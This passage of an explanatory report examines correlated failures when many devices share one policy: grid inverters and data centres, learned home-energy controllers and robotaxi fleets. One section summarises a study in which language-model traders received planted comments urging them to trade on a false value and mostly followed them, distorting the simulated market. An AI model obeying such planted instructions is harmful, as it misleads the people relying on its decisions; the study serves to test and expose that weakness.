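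The inverters miscalculated frequency only during a fault, so the main remedy was to have them wait several seconds before acting on an extreme reading. When another fire caused faults in October 2017, no solar power dropped out because of a false frequency reading, but other shared flaws still caused a loss of about 900 MW.

E&E News' *Why solar ‘tripping’ is a grid threat for renewables* describes a similar loss in Texas. After a fault near Odessa on 9 May 2021, more than 13 percent of the state grid's solar capacity went offline. All of it was back within six minutes.

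These inverters followed fixed settings that engineers or standards committees had chosen, and none used a learned control policy. The cases are evidence about the effects of copying a flaw across many devices, but they aren't direct evidence about whether training makes such a flaw more or less likely.

### Data centres that left the grid together

Northern Virginia has the largest cluster of data centres in the world, and in recent years it has had the largest losses of electricity demand caused by shared settings. A data centre has batteries and backup generators to keep its computers running. When the grid voltage drops, even for a few hundredths of a second, switches transfer the building to its own supply, and the grid loses as much demand as a town would use.

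NERC investigated the first large case, which occurred on 10 July 2024. *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a Power Magazine commentary by the data-centre engineer Shalin Savalia, recounts its findings. Lightning protection failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Because most line faults are brief, equipment at each end of a line automatically tries to reconnect it, and here each end tried three times. The line therefore faulted six times in 82 seconds, each fault lasting at most 66 milliseconds. During each fault, the voltage in the area fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

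About 1.5 GW of data-centre load left the grid, 1.26 GW of it at the third voltage dip. The buildings had a setting that counts dips and, after three within a minute, typically keeps the site on backup power until someone reconnects it by hand, which in this case took hours. Engineers had chosen the setting to protect each building from an unreliable supply, without considering how the utility reconnects its lines. Savalia points out that the industry had copied reference designs from site to site, so that "correlated design produced correlated tripping". A second event, also of about 1.5 GW, followed on 17 February 2025.

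The third was much larger. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a conductor pulled free from its fitting on another 230-kilovolt line. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that about 3,800 MW of load switched to backup power, the largest such event in the history of PJM, which runs the grid there. Early accounts gave lower figures, such as the roughly 3,000 MW in *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026). The local utility, Dominion, recorded 2,970 MW in a first wave, so the early figure may leave out the load that switched later.

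Dominion recorded a second loss of 1,099 MW about a minute later. The first loss had left the lines lightly loaded, and the resulting high voltage caused more data centres to disconnect. On a larger scale, the same process can bring down a grid. In 2014 work that Sygensys cites, Kundu and Hiskens warned that electric car chargers that disconnect together after a voltage dip could also push the voltage on local lines too high.

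The details are still preliminary. The two waves Dominion reported add up to 4,069 MW, more than the total either company gave. PJM's readings show demand falling from 99,984 to 96,205 MW by 7:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion says the second wave happened. The companies also haven't confirmed that the sites were counting dips again. The timing fits that explanation, because the first wave came three seconds after another failed attempt to reconnect the line, but this time the load returned within 30 minutes.

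The event could also have been larger. Dominion's two main data-centre clusters have drawn up to 4.2 and 2.2 GW. Those peaks came at different times, so their sum of 6.4 GW is an upper bound, but an event could still be well above 3.8 GW.

Other grids have seen the same behavior on a smaller scale. Owens, who founded an energy data platform, lists four sudden drops in data-centre demand in Ireland. The drops grew from 74 MW in January 2022 to 387 MW in May 2025. He also lists a loss of about 1,560 MW in West Texas in December 2022, but this is weaker evidence about data centres than the total suggests, because identified electronic loads accounted for only 162 MW of it and oil and gas sites for far more.

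### Why Virginia had no blackout

Losing 3.8 GW would exceed the largest loss that the grid in either Britain or continental Europe is planned to withstand, yet no customer lost power because of it in Virginia. The main reason is the size of the grid. PJM belongs to the Eastern Interconnection, which covers most of the United States and Canada east of the Rocky Mountains, and all the generators on it share any sudden imbalance. PJM's exports to its neighbors rose from 2.1 to 5.3 GW in the 30 seconds before 7:56:45, so the neighbors initially took most of the surplus.

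The frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz, compared with 60.047 Hz in July 2024. In Texas, which has a separate and much smaller grid, a single industrial site that repeatedly shed 400 to 700 MW took the frequency as high as 60.11 Hz, according to Owens. That exceeded the 60.092 Hz peak with a fifth of the load or less. On the British grid with 120 GW·s of stored energy, losing 3.8 GW of load would initially raise the frequency by about 0.8 Hz per second.

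It also helped that demand fell rather than rose. PJM had too much power and restored its balance in nine minutes by turning power stations down. After a sudden rise, an operator has to find extra power at once or cut some customers off. The Virginia events are therefore poor evidence that a grid could cope with 3.8 GW of chargers switching on together, though on a grid as large as the Eastern Interconnection the frequency would probably have moved by a similar amount.

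Voltage came closer to being a problem. Grid operators install capacitors to hold voltage up when lines are busy, and these now pushed the already high voltage higher. Some capacitors disconnected automatically, and staff switched in reactors, which pull voltage down. Nearby power stations also absorbed reactive power, the part of the current that sustains voltage without delivering energy. PJM reported large swings in voltage but no significant effect on reliability. Controlling the voltage might have been harder at night, with fewer generators running to absorb the excess reactive power.

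### Rules for staying connected

The obvious remedy is ride-through, a device's ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centres "should not disconnect from the grid", since the protection system had cleared the fault normally. PJM compared them to wind and solar inverters, for which it introduced voluntary ride-through guidelines in 2019.

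Federal rules for data centres are arriving in stages. NERC issued an alert in May 2026 calling for better models and data on protective settings. On 16 July, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit the first mandatory standards for large computing loads by 31 December 2026. These will cover connection requirements and the data that owners must supply, but will not set a minimum ride-through, which PJM expects in 2027. Utility Dive reports that NERC must also deliver a plan for further standards by March.

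PJM has moved faster on its own grid, partly because FERC ordered it in June 2026 to show that its rules for large loads were adequate. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) sets out a proposal that PJM planned to file in November. A data centre could reduce its demand during a voltage dip, but it would have to return to more than 90 percent of its previous level within two seconds of the voltage recovering. It would also have to keep its demand within 10 percent of the previous level while the frequency stayed within set limits. The range for continuous operation is 58.8 to 61.2 Hz, so a data centre could not disconnect because the frequency rose to 60.092 Hz.

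A rule that specifies only a recovery time does not cover settings that disconnect a site after a certain number of voltage dips. Dominion's rule does, by requiring new data centres to withstand at least six reconnection attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each, similar to the sequence of July 2024. American Electric Power, another utility in PJM, requires only two, so a site that met only that minimum could still have left the grid at the third dip.

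Existing data centres are harder to fix than new ones. Texas adopted ride-through rules that took effect on 1 August 2026, but they exempt data centres that were operating by 14 November 2025, as well as many that had signed connection agreements by then. According to Savalia's commentary, some installed equipment cannot ride through, and some manufacturers never designed their firmware to be adjusted for it. Germany could send electricians to its solar panels because the fix was usually a change of settings, but replacing the power supply of a working data centre is a much larger job.

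A ride-through rule also sets the same minimum for every site. If owners build exactly to it, their sites will all stay connected through ordinary faults but may all disconnect in a slightly worse one, as German inverters would have done at 50.2 Hz. The proposed PJM rule permits sites to stay connected beyond the minimum but does not require their disconnection limits to differ. Common rules should therefore make mass disconnections rarer, but could make those that still happen larger.

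Savalia also points out that loads reconnecting to the grid in one block cause a second sudden change in demand, this time an increase, while power stations are still adjusting to the first. PJM plans to develop limits in early 2027 on how fast large computing loads may change their demand.

### Unexplained oscillations in Australia

*Mysterious voltage oscillations* (Parkinson, 1 December 2026) reported that voltage oscillations of unknown origin had appeared on the Australian grid. The suspected cause is rooftop or other small-scale solar. The oscillations could delay plans to run the grid without conventional generators, whose spinning machines help steady the voltage.

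A shared setting is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation. Australian standards require small solar inverters to adjust their output when the voltage changes, and many identical responses can over-correct, as batteries do when they follow the same price. Oscillations can also come from a single faulty plant, or from equipment that works well alone but badly in combination. The source can be hard to find. In an earlier case, AEMO's *West Murray Zone Power System Oscillations 2020 2021* traced voltage oscillations to a likely area in north-west Victoria, but found no clear connection with several of the factors it examined.

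In July, before the December report, AEMO had recommended that a future review treat oscillations as a priority risk, because they can contribute to a cascade of voltage failures. Small rooftop systems make such a review difficult because the operator sees a hundred thousand of them mostly as a change in demand, whereas a solar farm has its own meter and an engineer the operator can call.

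## What changes when the shared policy is learned?

The inverters, trains and data centres that disconnected together were all following rules or settings that engineers had chosen. A learned control policy can cause the same kinds of correlated failure, because makers also copy it across a fleet. Learning adds a further risk, because training often simulates a single home whose choices do not affect the price, while the finished policy runs in many homes whose combined choices do. A developer can instead simulate the whole fleet during training, and the resulting policy may spread demand better than a simple hand-written rule. Nearly all the evidence for both this risk and the possible benefit comes from simulations.

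### How reinforcement learning trains a controller

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A controller, or agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The training program repeats this many times and adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely.

Lee, Wang and Niyato (2020), in *Demand-Side Scheduling Based on Deep Actor-Critic Learning for Smart Grids*, use this method to schedule household appliances such as washing machines and water heaters. Every half hour, the agent observes which appliances are running or waiting and what the last electricity price was. It can then delay each waiting appliance by up to half an hour. Its reward is

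reward = −(price × energy used) + w × (energy used)

The price term encourages the agent to wait for cheap electricity. With that term alone, the best policy would be to run nothing, so the energy term, weighted by w, rewards the agent for getting the household's tasks done.

The policy is usually a neural network, a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, its weights. During training, the network gives each possible action a probability, and the program draws one at random. Each weight then changes in proportion to

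(reward that followed − reward expected) × (effect of the weight on the log of the action's probability)

Training makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected and less likely when it turns out worse. Each change is tiny, so training takes many steps. *EnergyBridge* (2026), a benchmark for home energy controllers, trained one policy per region for about ten million steps. Each policy's network has two layers of 256 units, with more than 65,000 weights between them. The reward penalizes energy use, high-priced energy, discomfort while people are home, and consumption during demand response events.

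A learned policy can look much like a rule an engineer would write. The trained agent in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning for the Coordination of Distributed Energy Resources* (2026) charged a battery when power was cheap and cooled the building just before the two daily price peaks. Copies of such a policy respond to the same prices in the same direction, as hand-written schedulers do.

Agents share weights when one network chooses the actions for all of them. Given the same inputs, they have the same probability of taking each action, so they can behave differently only because their inputs differ or because each action is drawn at random. Sharing can begin during training, when experience from every home updates the same network, or only afterwards, when a maker copies a finished policy. The maker may also remove the random draw after training. *EnergyBridge*, for example, evaluates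 its trained policies deterministically, so the same inputs always produce the same action.

Training one policy for all homes is attractive because each separate policy would need its own data and computing time. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management via Policy Transfer* (Bley and Peric, 2025) studies how well a learned controller transfers between buildings with different heat pumps, heat storage, solar panels and insulation. One of its methods varies the simulated building during training, which prepares a policy for unfamiliar houses but not for price changes caused by all the other houses using the same policy.

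### What commercial home-energy products learn

Buyers can learn little about a home battery's control policy from the label "AI-powered". Peacock (2026), in *The Truth About ‘AI-Powered’ Home Batteries*, advises them to ask whether the AI makes the decisions, forecasts the household's usage or explains what the system is doing. Peacock, an electrical engineer who founded a solar comparison site, adds that a rules-based optimizer is valuable but should be called energy management software.

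The risk of correlated failure depends on which part of the controller is learned. If a product learns to forecast one family's hot water use, its errors will mostly differ from home to home. A learned forecast of tomorrow's prices or sunshine can be wrong for a whole region at once, and an ordinary optimizer using that forecast will then produce the same flawed schedule in every home. With a fully learned policy, the network chooses the action directly, so engineers may have no separate forecast to check.

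Companies rarely publish enough to show which design they use. 1KOMMA5° (2026), a renewable energy company, announced in March that its Heartbeat AI platform had optimized more than 60,000 energy systems in Europe, with 600 MW of flexible capacity. According to pv magazine Australia's *1komma5 home energy ecosystem optimised with new ai platform* (2026), the platform makes over 4.8 million trading decisions a day in response to prices, weather and grid demand. That is about 80 per system, or one every 18 minutes. Either a fully learned policy or a conventional optimizer that replans with new forecasts could work at that pace. The article also reports that the company can tune the AI to each home's usage, which should make the homes behave less alike.

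The household schedulers with published designs, such as those in the British charging trial and the Atlanta neighborhood, are optimizers. Fully learned home policies are common in research. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026), a review, found 2,029 documents in its search for reinforcement learning. One of its examples controlled heating and ventilation in a real building and cut heating demand by 16.7 percent compared with a rule-based controller. The evidence suggests that in 2026 most products combine learned forecasts with hand-written optimization, while fully learned policies are used mainly in simulations and small trials. Robotaxi fleets, by contrast, already run learned policies at scale.

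### One home in training, a million in use

A developer who trains a charging policy on last year's prices assumes that the charger cannot move the market, because the recorded prices stay the same whatever the simulated charger does. This is reasonable for one home with a 7 kW charger. A million copies of the policy can move the price, but training did not include this effect. The Belgian battery rules had the same weakness, since their thresholds came from a market without the batteries.

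Suppose that, before any cars charge, electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) at 2 a.m. and 12 cents at 3 a.m. Each price rises by 2 cents for every GW of charging in that hour. Cars that together draw 5 GW must each charge for one of the two hours.

| Choice | Charging at 2 a.m. and 3 a.m. | Price at 2 a.m. | Price at 3 a.m. | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All choose 2 a.m. | 5 GW and 0 GW | 20 cents | 12 cents | €1,000,000 |
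| All choose 3 a.m. | 0 GW and 5 GW | 10 cents | 22 cents | €1,100,000 |
| 60 percent choose 2 a.m. | 3 GW and 2 GW | 16 cents | 16 cents | €800,000 |

A policy trained in a simulation of one home learns to charge the car at 2 a.m., when the price is 10 cents. Once every home runs it, the 2 a.m. price rises to 20 cents, while the 3 a.m. price is still 12. The maker retrains the policy on these new prices, and all the cars move to 3 a.m. The price is then 10 cents at 2 a.m. and 22 at 3 a.m., so the next update moves them all back to 2 a.m. Each time, training finds the best choice for one home at the recorded prices. A larger network or more careful training would not help, because the error is in the simulated market, where prices stay the same however many homes charge at once.

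With a 60/40 split, both prices are 16 cents and no home can save money by switching. (A 55/45 split has the lowest total cost, but it saves only another €2,500.) A shared policy can produce the 60/40 split by having each car choose 2 a.m. with probability 0.6. At 7 kW per car, 5 GW is about 714,000 cars, so if they choose independently, the 2 a.m. load would typically miss its 3 GW target by only about 3 MW.

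A deterministic policy that gets the same inputs in every home has to put all the cars in the same hour, even if it was trained on their joint effect. The better of its two options is still 2 a.m., at 20 cents. To spread the cars out, it needs a random draw or an input that differs between homes, such as a serial number.

*PowerMarketJax* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated a similar reversal using data from 1,200 Belgian households with solar panels. Each simulated household had an 11 kWh battery and could trade in a local auction every 15 minutes. In one test, some households followed a fixed schedule, not a learned one, charging from 11 a.m. to 3 p.m. and discharging from 6 p.m. to 10 p.m. When only one household followed the schedule, it gained €1.13 a day. The gain shrank as others joined, became a loss once 210 to 240 households took part, and reached −€1.25 per household when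 all 1,200 did.

The households raised the midday price by charging together and lowered the evening price by discharging together, until the price gap they were trying to exploit no longer covered energy losses and battery wear. When 600 households followed the schedule, each household that left its battery idle gained €0.57 a day. A developer who tested the schedule on one home, or against past prices, would have seen only the profit. The turning point, at about a fifth of the homes, applies to this small local market and not to a national one.

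Pan and colleagues also trained agents together in the same market, so prices during training responded to all of the agents. They used two learning methods, each with shared and with separate weights. With separate weights, the agents learned to charge around midday and sell in the evening, though under one method only some households did so. With shared weights, the batteries stayed nearly empty. This avoided the losses from herding but also missed the profit that up to about 200 homes could have made.

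Even so, one of the shared policies had the highest average profit, lowering the daily cost per household from €1.20 to between €0.69 and €0.77. The comparison overstates the savings because every simulated day began with the batteries half full of free energy, which real batteries don't get. The learned policies sold this energy first, while the baseline left the batteries idle. At the baseline's average local price, the 3.85 kWh available for sale is worth about 90 cents, more than the whole improvement.

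Including other agents in training does not by itself make a policy good for the grid. In another of the simulations, a network operator in Switzerland pays 24 battery owners to relieve an overloaded line. Trained agents with shared weights learned to schedule charging that overloaded the line, and the operator had to buy relief in 18.7 percent of hours, up from 5.0 percent. In a version with 34 owners, the agents' own charging no longer counted towards the need for relief, and each agent's daily income fell from about 118 Swiss francs to 1. The agents had learned their joint effect on the line very well, but their reward included only their profit, not the strain they caused.

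### Do homes that learn together spread out?

In simulations by Lee and colleagues, households did spread out their demand, but the conditions were favorable. The price rose with the ratio of peak to average demand, so the agents paid more when they acted at the same time. A second network, used only in training, took the state of every household as input and helped evaluate each agent's actions. In a test with 32 identical households, each with its own policy, the trained agents spread the morning peak across the afternoon. Random delays of up to half an hour lowered the peak only somewhat and moved it later.

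The evening peak shrank less, perhaps because each training batch ended at midnight, so the agents had little chance to learn that tasks could wait until the early morning. Agents did much worse when they could not observe the previous price, but removing the time of day from their observations made little difference. Lee and colleagues suggest that the price helped because it gave agents indirect information about what the other households were doing. A shared signal can therefore help devices avoid running at the same time if they have learned in training what it implies about the rest of the fleet.

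One test of policy sharing simulated eight households in pairs, with one policy per pair. Compared with eight separate policies, the shared policies earned a similar reward and slightly reduced energy costs, but left more tasks waiting in the queue. Because the eight homes still ran four different policies, the experiment is weak evidence about a fleet that runs only one.

In *GridLearn* (2021), Pigott, Crozier and colleagues tested a harder case, in which agents choose actions at the same time without knowing what the others will do. They simulated 192 buildings on one local network. Learned controllers managed heating and cooling, hot water, batteries and solar inverters in 96 of them, while the other 96 followed a fixed daily rule. Each learned controller had its own weights and received a reward for keeping the voltage at its own connection close to normal.

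The number of readings more than 4 percent above normal voltage fell by 34 percent, from 812 to 532. Smaller deviations hardly changed, and overall voltage deviation improved by only 0.5 percent. A low learning rate, which makes each training update smaller, helped the researchers avoid oscillation.

The controllers converged on similar strategies although they shared no weights. Similar rewards and conditions can apparently lead separate learners to much the same policy, so the number of trained networks in a fleet may overstate its diversity. In this case the similarity may have been harmless or even useful. Pigott and colleagues think the agents probably learned to respond less strongly because a strong joint response would overshoot. This would amount to a lower gain in the earlier feedback example. However, half the buildings followed fixed rules, so the simulation doesn't show whether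 a fully learned network would be as stable.

A developer can also train a network specifically to keep devices from running in step. Singh and Bajaria (2019), in *Thermostatic control for demand response using distributed averaging and deep neural networks*, used one to choose delays for thermostatic loads. The hardware test of their underlying method used LEDs in place of air conditioners.

#### Taking turns

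Coordination is harder when each agent bears the full inconvenience of shifting its use but shares the benefit with everyone. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) gives an example with two consumers who both want to run a 5 kW appliance for ten hours, starting at the same time. Electricity costs $5 per kWh while total demand is at most 5 kW and $10 above that. If both start at the preferred time, each pays $500, for a total of $1,000. If one waits ten hours, each pays only $250 for energy, but the one who waits also bears an inconvenience worth $300. The combined cost falls to $800, but the consumer who waits is worse off, at $550 instead of $500, so neither has a reason to be the one who waits.

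In a larger simulation, consumers used reinforcement learning to minimize their own costs. With six consumers, the highest daily cost over 130 test days was more than double the highest under the best central schedule. This comparison covers only the worst days, so the average gap may be smaller.

When the game is repeated, consumers can avoid colliding by taking turns at the preferred time. In a simplified two-player version, Perera and colleagues found that turn-taking emerges when one player starts at the preferred time, the other starts away from it, and each then copies the other's last move. Two players with the same deterministic strategy cannot take turns, because they choose the same time in every round and collide, whether at the preferred time or away from it.

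To encourage turn-taking, the researchers gave the agent a bonus in training when it accepted a cost that helped others and reduced the total cost. With a moderate inconvenience cost, this lowered the players' costs by about 25 percent. When only one side used the bonus, both sides still did better than when neither did, although the side not using it sometimes gained more. The "humans" in this hybrid population are equations with ordinary payoffs, so the result does not show how real households would respond.

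### Better models that make the same mistakes

Some learned agents are large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which developers train on a broad range of text rather than for one device. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such models act alike when they trade in a simulated financial market. Adding agents averages out their independent errors but not the errors they share, whether the agents are these simulated traders or a million car chargers.

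The researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price movements and analysts' views. They removed each model's normal response to the price gap and compared what was left. Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated, but sharing a maker made no significant difference. The shared part accounted for about half of a single model's variance, so adding more traders could at best halve that variance. The seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the link with capability is less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest.

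In the simulated market, similar behavior was useful as long as the information was accurate. The market contained copies of one model and traders who acted at random. As the models' share grew, the price followed the true value more closely. Every model then received eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When all the traders were models, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its level with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, did worse than chance, trading in the right direction only 42 percent of the time.

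This test is deliberately severe. The comments also instructed the models to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measures how readily they follow bad instructions. Ross and colleagues leave open whether the same pattern arises outside finance. For device fleets, the closest parallel is a false price feed. The more closely a charger follows prices, the more reliably it will respond to a false one, as will every other charger running the same policy.

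### Blind spots that every copy shares

A learned policy is dependable only for inputs similar to those in its training. Suppose a price server fails and the software records the missing price as zero. The policy still produces an action, and every copy produces the same one. If the training never included a price of zero, nobody can be sure in advance what that action will be.

Hand-written settings can also give every device the same flaw, as they did with the German inverters and British trains. But anyone could read the inverters' 50.2 hertz threshold in the rules. A neural network may contain an equally sharp threshold that isn't written down anywhere, and the maker can find it only by trying many inputs and looking for a sudden change in behavior.

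Testing devices one at a time can also be misleading about the risk. Suppose a charger wrongly switches on in one of every 1,000 voltage dips. If the failures are independent, each dip switches on about 1,000 of a million chargers, adding 7 MW of demand. If the cause is instead a particular kind of dip that triggers the same flaw in every copy, 999 of every 1,000 dips add no demand and the other adds 7 GW. A single charger has the same failure rate in both cases, so no test of its reliability alone can distinguish the two. Testing more copies with the same inputs doesn't help either.

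*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) concludes that an AI system may work as intended locally while contributing to serious harm globally. It recommends monitoring and simulating whole networks of agents as well as evaluating each one. A developer can test one copy of a charging policy to learn what it does with an unusual input, and sharing weights makes this easier because there is only one neural network to examine. But finding out what happens when a million homes take the same action requires a model of the market or the grid.

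To find blind spots that different agents share, the Gradient Institute report *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving all the agents the same familiar and unfamiliar cases and comparing how often they disagree. Agents that differ on familiar cases but make the same mistake on new ones probably share a weakness. The report covers language-model agents within one organisation, and its example of five fraud detectors built on the same model is hypothetical. The test would be pointless for exact copies of a charging policy, since they always agree. It would be more useful for chargers from different makers that may contain the same component or have learned from the same data.

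Agreement between learned systems is weaker evidence that they are right than it appears. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If a question has four options and errors are random, two wrong answers would match a third of the time. A backup controller that confirms the main controller's decision may therefore add little safety if both learned from similar data.

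Further training can create problems that no test of the original policy would reveal. Hammond and colleagues give the example of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. With a single agent, it finds the best policy under modest conditions, but with several agents it can cycle without settling, much like the cars that moved back and forth between 2 a.m. and 3 a.m. They suggest releasing updates gradually, watching for correlated behavior and using a greater variety of models. For the most important systems, they also raise the possibility of rules that limit the size of learning updates or prevent simultaneous ones.

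Gradual updates would help in the charging example. Suppose all the cars start out charging at 2 a.m., and each retrained policy goes to a random tenth of them. Charging at 2 a.m. falls from 5 GW to just under 3 GW after five updates, then stays between 2.7 and 3.2 GW. That is close to the 60/40 split, even though each new policy still sends all its cars to a single hour. Gradual release is less useful against a rare blind spot. If the triggering event happens once in ten years, a ten-week rollout will almost certainly finish before anyone sees the flaw.

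## What do robotaxi fleets show about shared learned policies?

A robotaxi relies heavily on learned software to recognize its surroundings and choose a path, and all the cars in a company's fleet normally run the same software. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had 3,000 cars giving more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control*. Other drivers can see these cars fail, and US law requires a public report on any safety defect, so robotaxis offer the best available record of what happens when thousands of machines run one policy outside a simulation.

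The record rarely shows which parts of a fleet's shared driving policy are learned. A robotaxi may also stop because it has lost its connection, because nobody has answered its request for help, or because of an ordinary programming error. None of these is evidence about learned policies. Of three large failures between December 2025 and June 2026, only the last clearly came from a flaw in how the cars drove.

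### Cars that stopped across Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan and could not move. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the stoppage began at 8:57 p.m., with minor collisions and passengers stranded on an expressway. A traffic police officer cited by Reuters said at least 100 cars had stopped. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan by late 2024, so probably around a tenth of its fleet there stopped.

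Police said that nobody was hurt and that passengers could open the doors, although some hesitated to step out into traffic. One passenger made more than 20 calls before customer service answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a Chinese news report.

The police said their preliminary finding was "system failure" and that the investigation was continuing. Two days later, a city transport official promised to publish the results. In early September, Baidu had still not disclosed the cause, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

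Unofficial accounts mostly blame a lost connection. Customer service told one passenger there was a network fault. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary that gives no source for its claim, states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers and followed a safety rule to stop where they were. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) said a flaw in the algorithms was also possible. The cars stopped on the same evening on different streets and in different traffic, which fits a central fault better than a misjudged road scene. It is less clear why most of the fleet was unaffected. Many cars may have been parked, or the fault may have affected only some of the servers.

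If the connection did fail, a shared online service went down in Wuhan and every affected car used the same fallback. Engineers usually write such fallbacks by hand, so the incident would provide little evidence about learned driving. It would show the danger of a common default. Stopping is sensible for one car that can no longer rely on its systems, but a hundred cars stopping on main roads can block a city.

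Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan the next day. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that China then stopped issuing new permits, which also affected Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, whose cars had not been involved. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China was issuing permits again by late July. Apollo Go returned to three Wuhan districts in early August, four months after the failure.

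A draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, finished in June, would require a car's onboard system to handle a poor connection or a failure of remote assistance, according to commentary by 数智研究社.

### Seventy helpers for three thousand cars

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. When it is unclear whether a car can go, the car may first send a confirmation request to a human agent and wait for the reply. In this system, which Waymo calls remote assistance, the agents respond to requests but do not steer the car, and the software can reject their advice.

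The arrangement worked for about five hours. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator, which licenses robotaxi services, that its cars had no notable trouble with the dark signals at first. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Many cars stopped more than once, although the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a later hearing describes these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says the total includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers. After more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, at least 63 cases according to the summary, people had to retrieve the car.

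Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. So few agents can serve so many cars for the same reason that a small transformer can serve a whole street: the cars rarely need help at the same time. Suppose the fleet sends a requests per minute, each request occupies an agent for m minutes, and c agents are free. The agents can keep up only if

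a × m < c

If 20 agents are free and each request takes one minute, they can handle 20 requests per minute. At 25 requests per minute, the queue grows by five cars every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait seven and a half minutes. Demand in this example is only a quarter above the limit, but the delay keeps growing as long as the excess lasts. A car waiting in a traffic lane can also add to the delay by holding up others behind it, some of which may then ask for help too.

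Waymo's filing does not give the number of requests or how long each took, but other figures suggest the daily average was manageable. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all the crossings happened in the six hours before the suspension and each needed a one-minute check, about 20 agents could have handled the average load. The requests must have come in bursts, taken much longer than a minute, or reached a team already busy with other cities.

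Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, attributed the overload to the scale of the blackout and the software's caution at fully dark signals, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Nightfall at about 5 p.m. could also have made many cars less certain at once, since they all judged the intersections with the same software. Waymo has not given nightfall as a cause, and a growing number of dark signals could explain the surge on its own.

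*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with self-driving cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes. Waymo's hotline, a second shared service, could not keep up either. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold.

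Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because the suspension stopped new rides but did not clear the cars already on the road. The agency warns that its records are incomplete and cannot be used to fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, while the city had documented at least four such incidents.

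#### Was the driving policy at fault?

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that experts first suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo's later account describes a queue instead, and the cars' 7,000 successful crossings show that the software could usually handle a dark traffic signal. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

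Software still helped create the queue, because it determined when a car requested help and what it did while waiting. Waymo says it added the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had far fewer cars. Because every car was equally cautious, a condition that made one car request help was likely to make many others do the same. Waymo has not published whether a learned component or a fixed rule triggered the requests.

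The legal scholar Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the industry's definition of a safe fallback should include a minimum standard, and that a self-driving car waiting for help should keep moving safely or reach such a fallback. A car that can clear the intersection without an agent's answer would cause much less trouble when the agents are busy. More agents would shorten the queue, but a company would have to pay for capacity it needs only a few times a year.

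### Closed lanes that only some cars entered

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. The remedy was new software, so the cars did not have to visit a workshop. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes 13 entries into such zones on three dates and mentions other events that it does not count.

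| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One entry into a planned construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more entries in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the entries and restricts freeway driving until it has better ways to respond to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
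| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall |
| 16 June | The software update begins |
| 25 June | Freeway driving starts to resume |
| 29 June | All driverless cars have the update |

The report estimates that 100 percent of the recalled cars had the defect, yet it describes only 13 entries, about one for every 300 cars. A low failure rate per car can therefore conceal a defect that the whole fleet shares. This one showed only when a car was on a freeway and came to a closure that its software misjudged. In Phoenix, the cars drove past signs that closed a ramp, and in the Bay Area they drove between cones that marked a closed lane.

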